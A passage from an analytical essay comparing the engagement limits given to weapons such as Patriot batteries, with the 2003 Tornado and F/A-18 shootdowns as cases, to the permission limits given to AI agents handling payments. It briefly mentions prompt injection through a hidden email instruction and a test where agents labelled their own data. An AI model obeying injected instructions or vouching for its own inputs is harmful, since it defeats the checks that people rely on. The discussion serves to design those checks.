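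The fourth field, the type of target, depends on the recognition software itself. Nothing outside the drone can confirm that the object below is a radar vehicle unless a person or another sensor is also observing it. A payment service would have the same weakness if it relied on the model to confirm that the recipient was really supplier 88.

The enemy also has good reason to deceive the software. It can build decoys that look like radars, or place a real radar among civilian trucks. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email does something comparable, since both control part of what the machine perceives. The Department of Defense's directive accounts for this by requiring weapons to work as expected against enemies who adapt to them. Testing can lower the error rate, but it can't make the software's judgement an independent check.

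### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery shot down the aircraft, killing both crew members. On 2 April, the Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles shot it down, killing the pilot.

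In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the Tornado. Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by how they flew, using criteria broad enough to cover the many types in service around the world. The descending Tornado met those criteria. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter, based on the threat from Iraq.

The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's transponder for the coded reply that identifies friendly aircraft but received none, probably because the transponder had lost power. They believed a missile was heading for their radar and fired in self-defence.

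The battery had more authority than the software's accuracy justified, which contributed to this accident in two ways. The target description covered much more than the threat the battery faced, and the software's classification helped determine which rules applied. Once the software classified the Tornado as a missile, the crew could treat it as an immediate threat to themselves, and the precautions for aircraft gave it little protection. DelegateGuard had a similar weakness in the test where agents labelled their own data.

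The transponder check also failed dangerously, because the lack of a reply from the Tornado removed one safeguard against shooting it down. By contrast, the payment service blocks the payment when the invoice agent doesn't get a required confirmation from the warehouse. A reply can prove that an aircraft is friendly, but silence can come from an enemy, a missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

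The crew might have learned more from other units, but the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a limited picture of the surrounding air traffic. The inquiry thought a fuller picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado.

Limits on the area, period and number of attacks would have done little to prevent the fatal shot. The battery was where it should have been, at a time when it was supposed to be on guard, and a limit of one attack would still have allowed the shot. A narrower target description, or a rule that required confirmation from a second source, could have prevented it. But either could also have let a real missile hit the battery, because the missile didn't fit the description or because the crew was still waiting for confirmation.

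In 2005 a US Defense Science Board task force examined Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, so the units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. Operators were supposed to catch such errors, but a person with a minute to decide and little information beyond the software's output can't do much to check it.

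### How much the two have in common

The principle is largely the same. A commander who draws an engagement box and a company that issues a payment credential both give a machine limited authority for a particular job, because they expect that it may make mistakes and that nobody will be there to stop it. But military rules don't always require the smallest sufficient box. A commander may deliberately choose a larger one to avoid delay, and in air defence, failing to fire can lead to as many deaths as firing wrongly.

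The mechanisms have much less in common. A capability prevents a forbidden action without relying on the model's judgement. An engagement box can come close to this for place, time and number, but its limit on targets is only as good as the software's ability to recognise them.

The commander also lacks the remedies that make an imperfect payment credential tolerable. A bank can sometimes recover a payment, and the company can cancel a credential while the agent is still using it. A drone that has lost radio contact can't receive an order to stop, and any deaths it causes are irreversible. This is a reason to make an engagement box much smaller than the equivalent software permission, and in some places to issue none. Governments also disagree about whether a person who sets such a box keeps meaningful control over the attacks that follow, and the comparison with access control doesn't resolve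 that disagreement.
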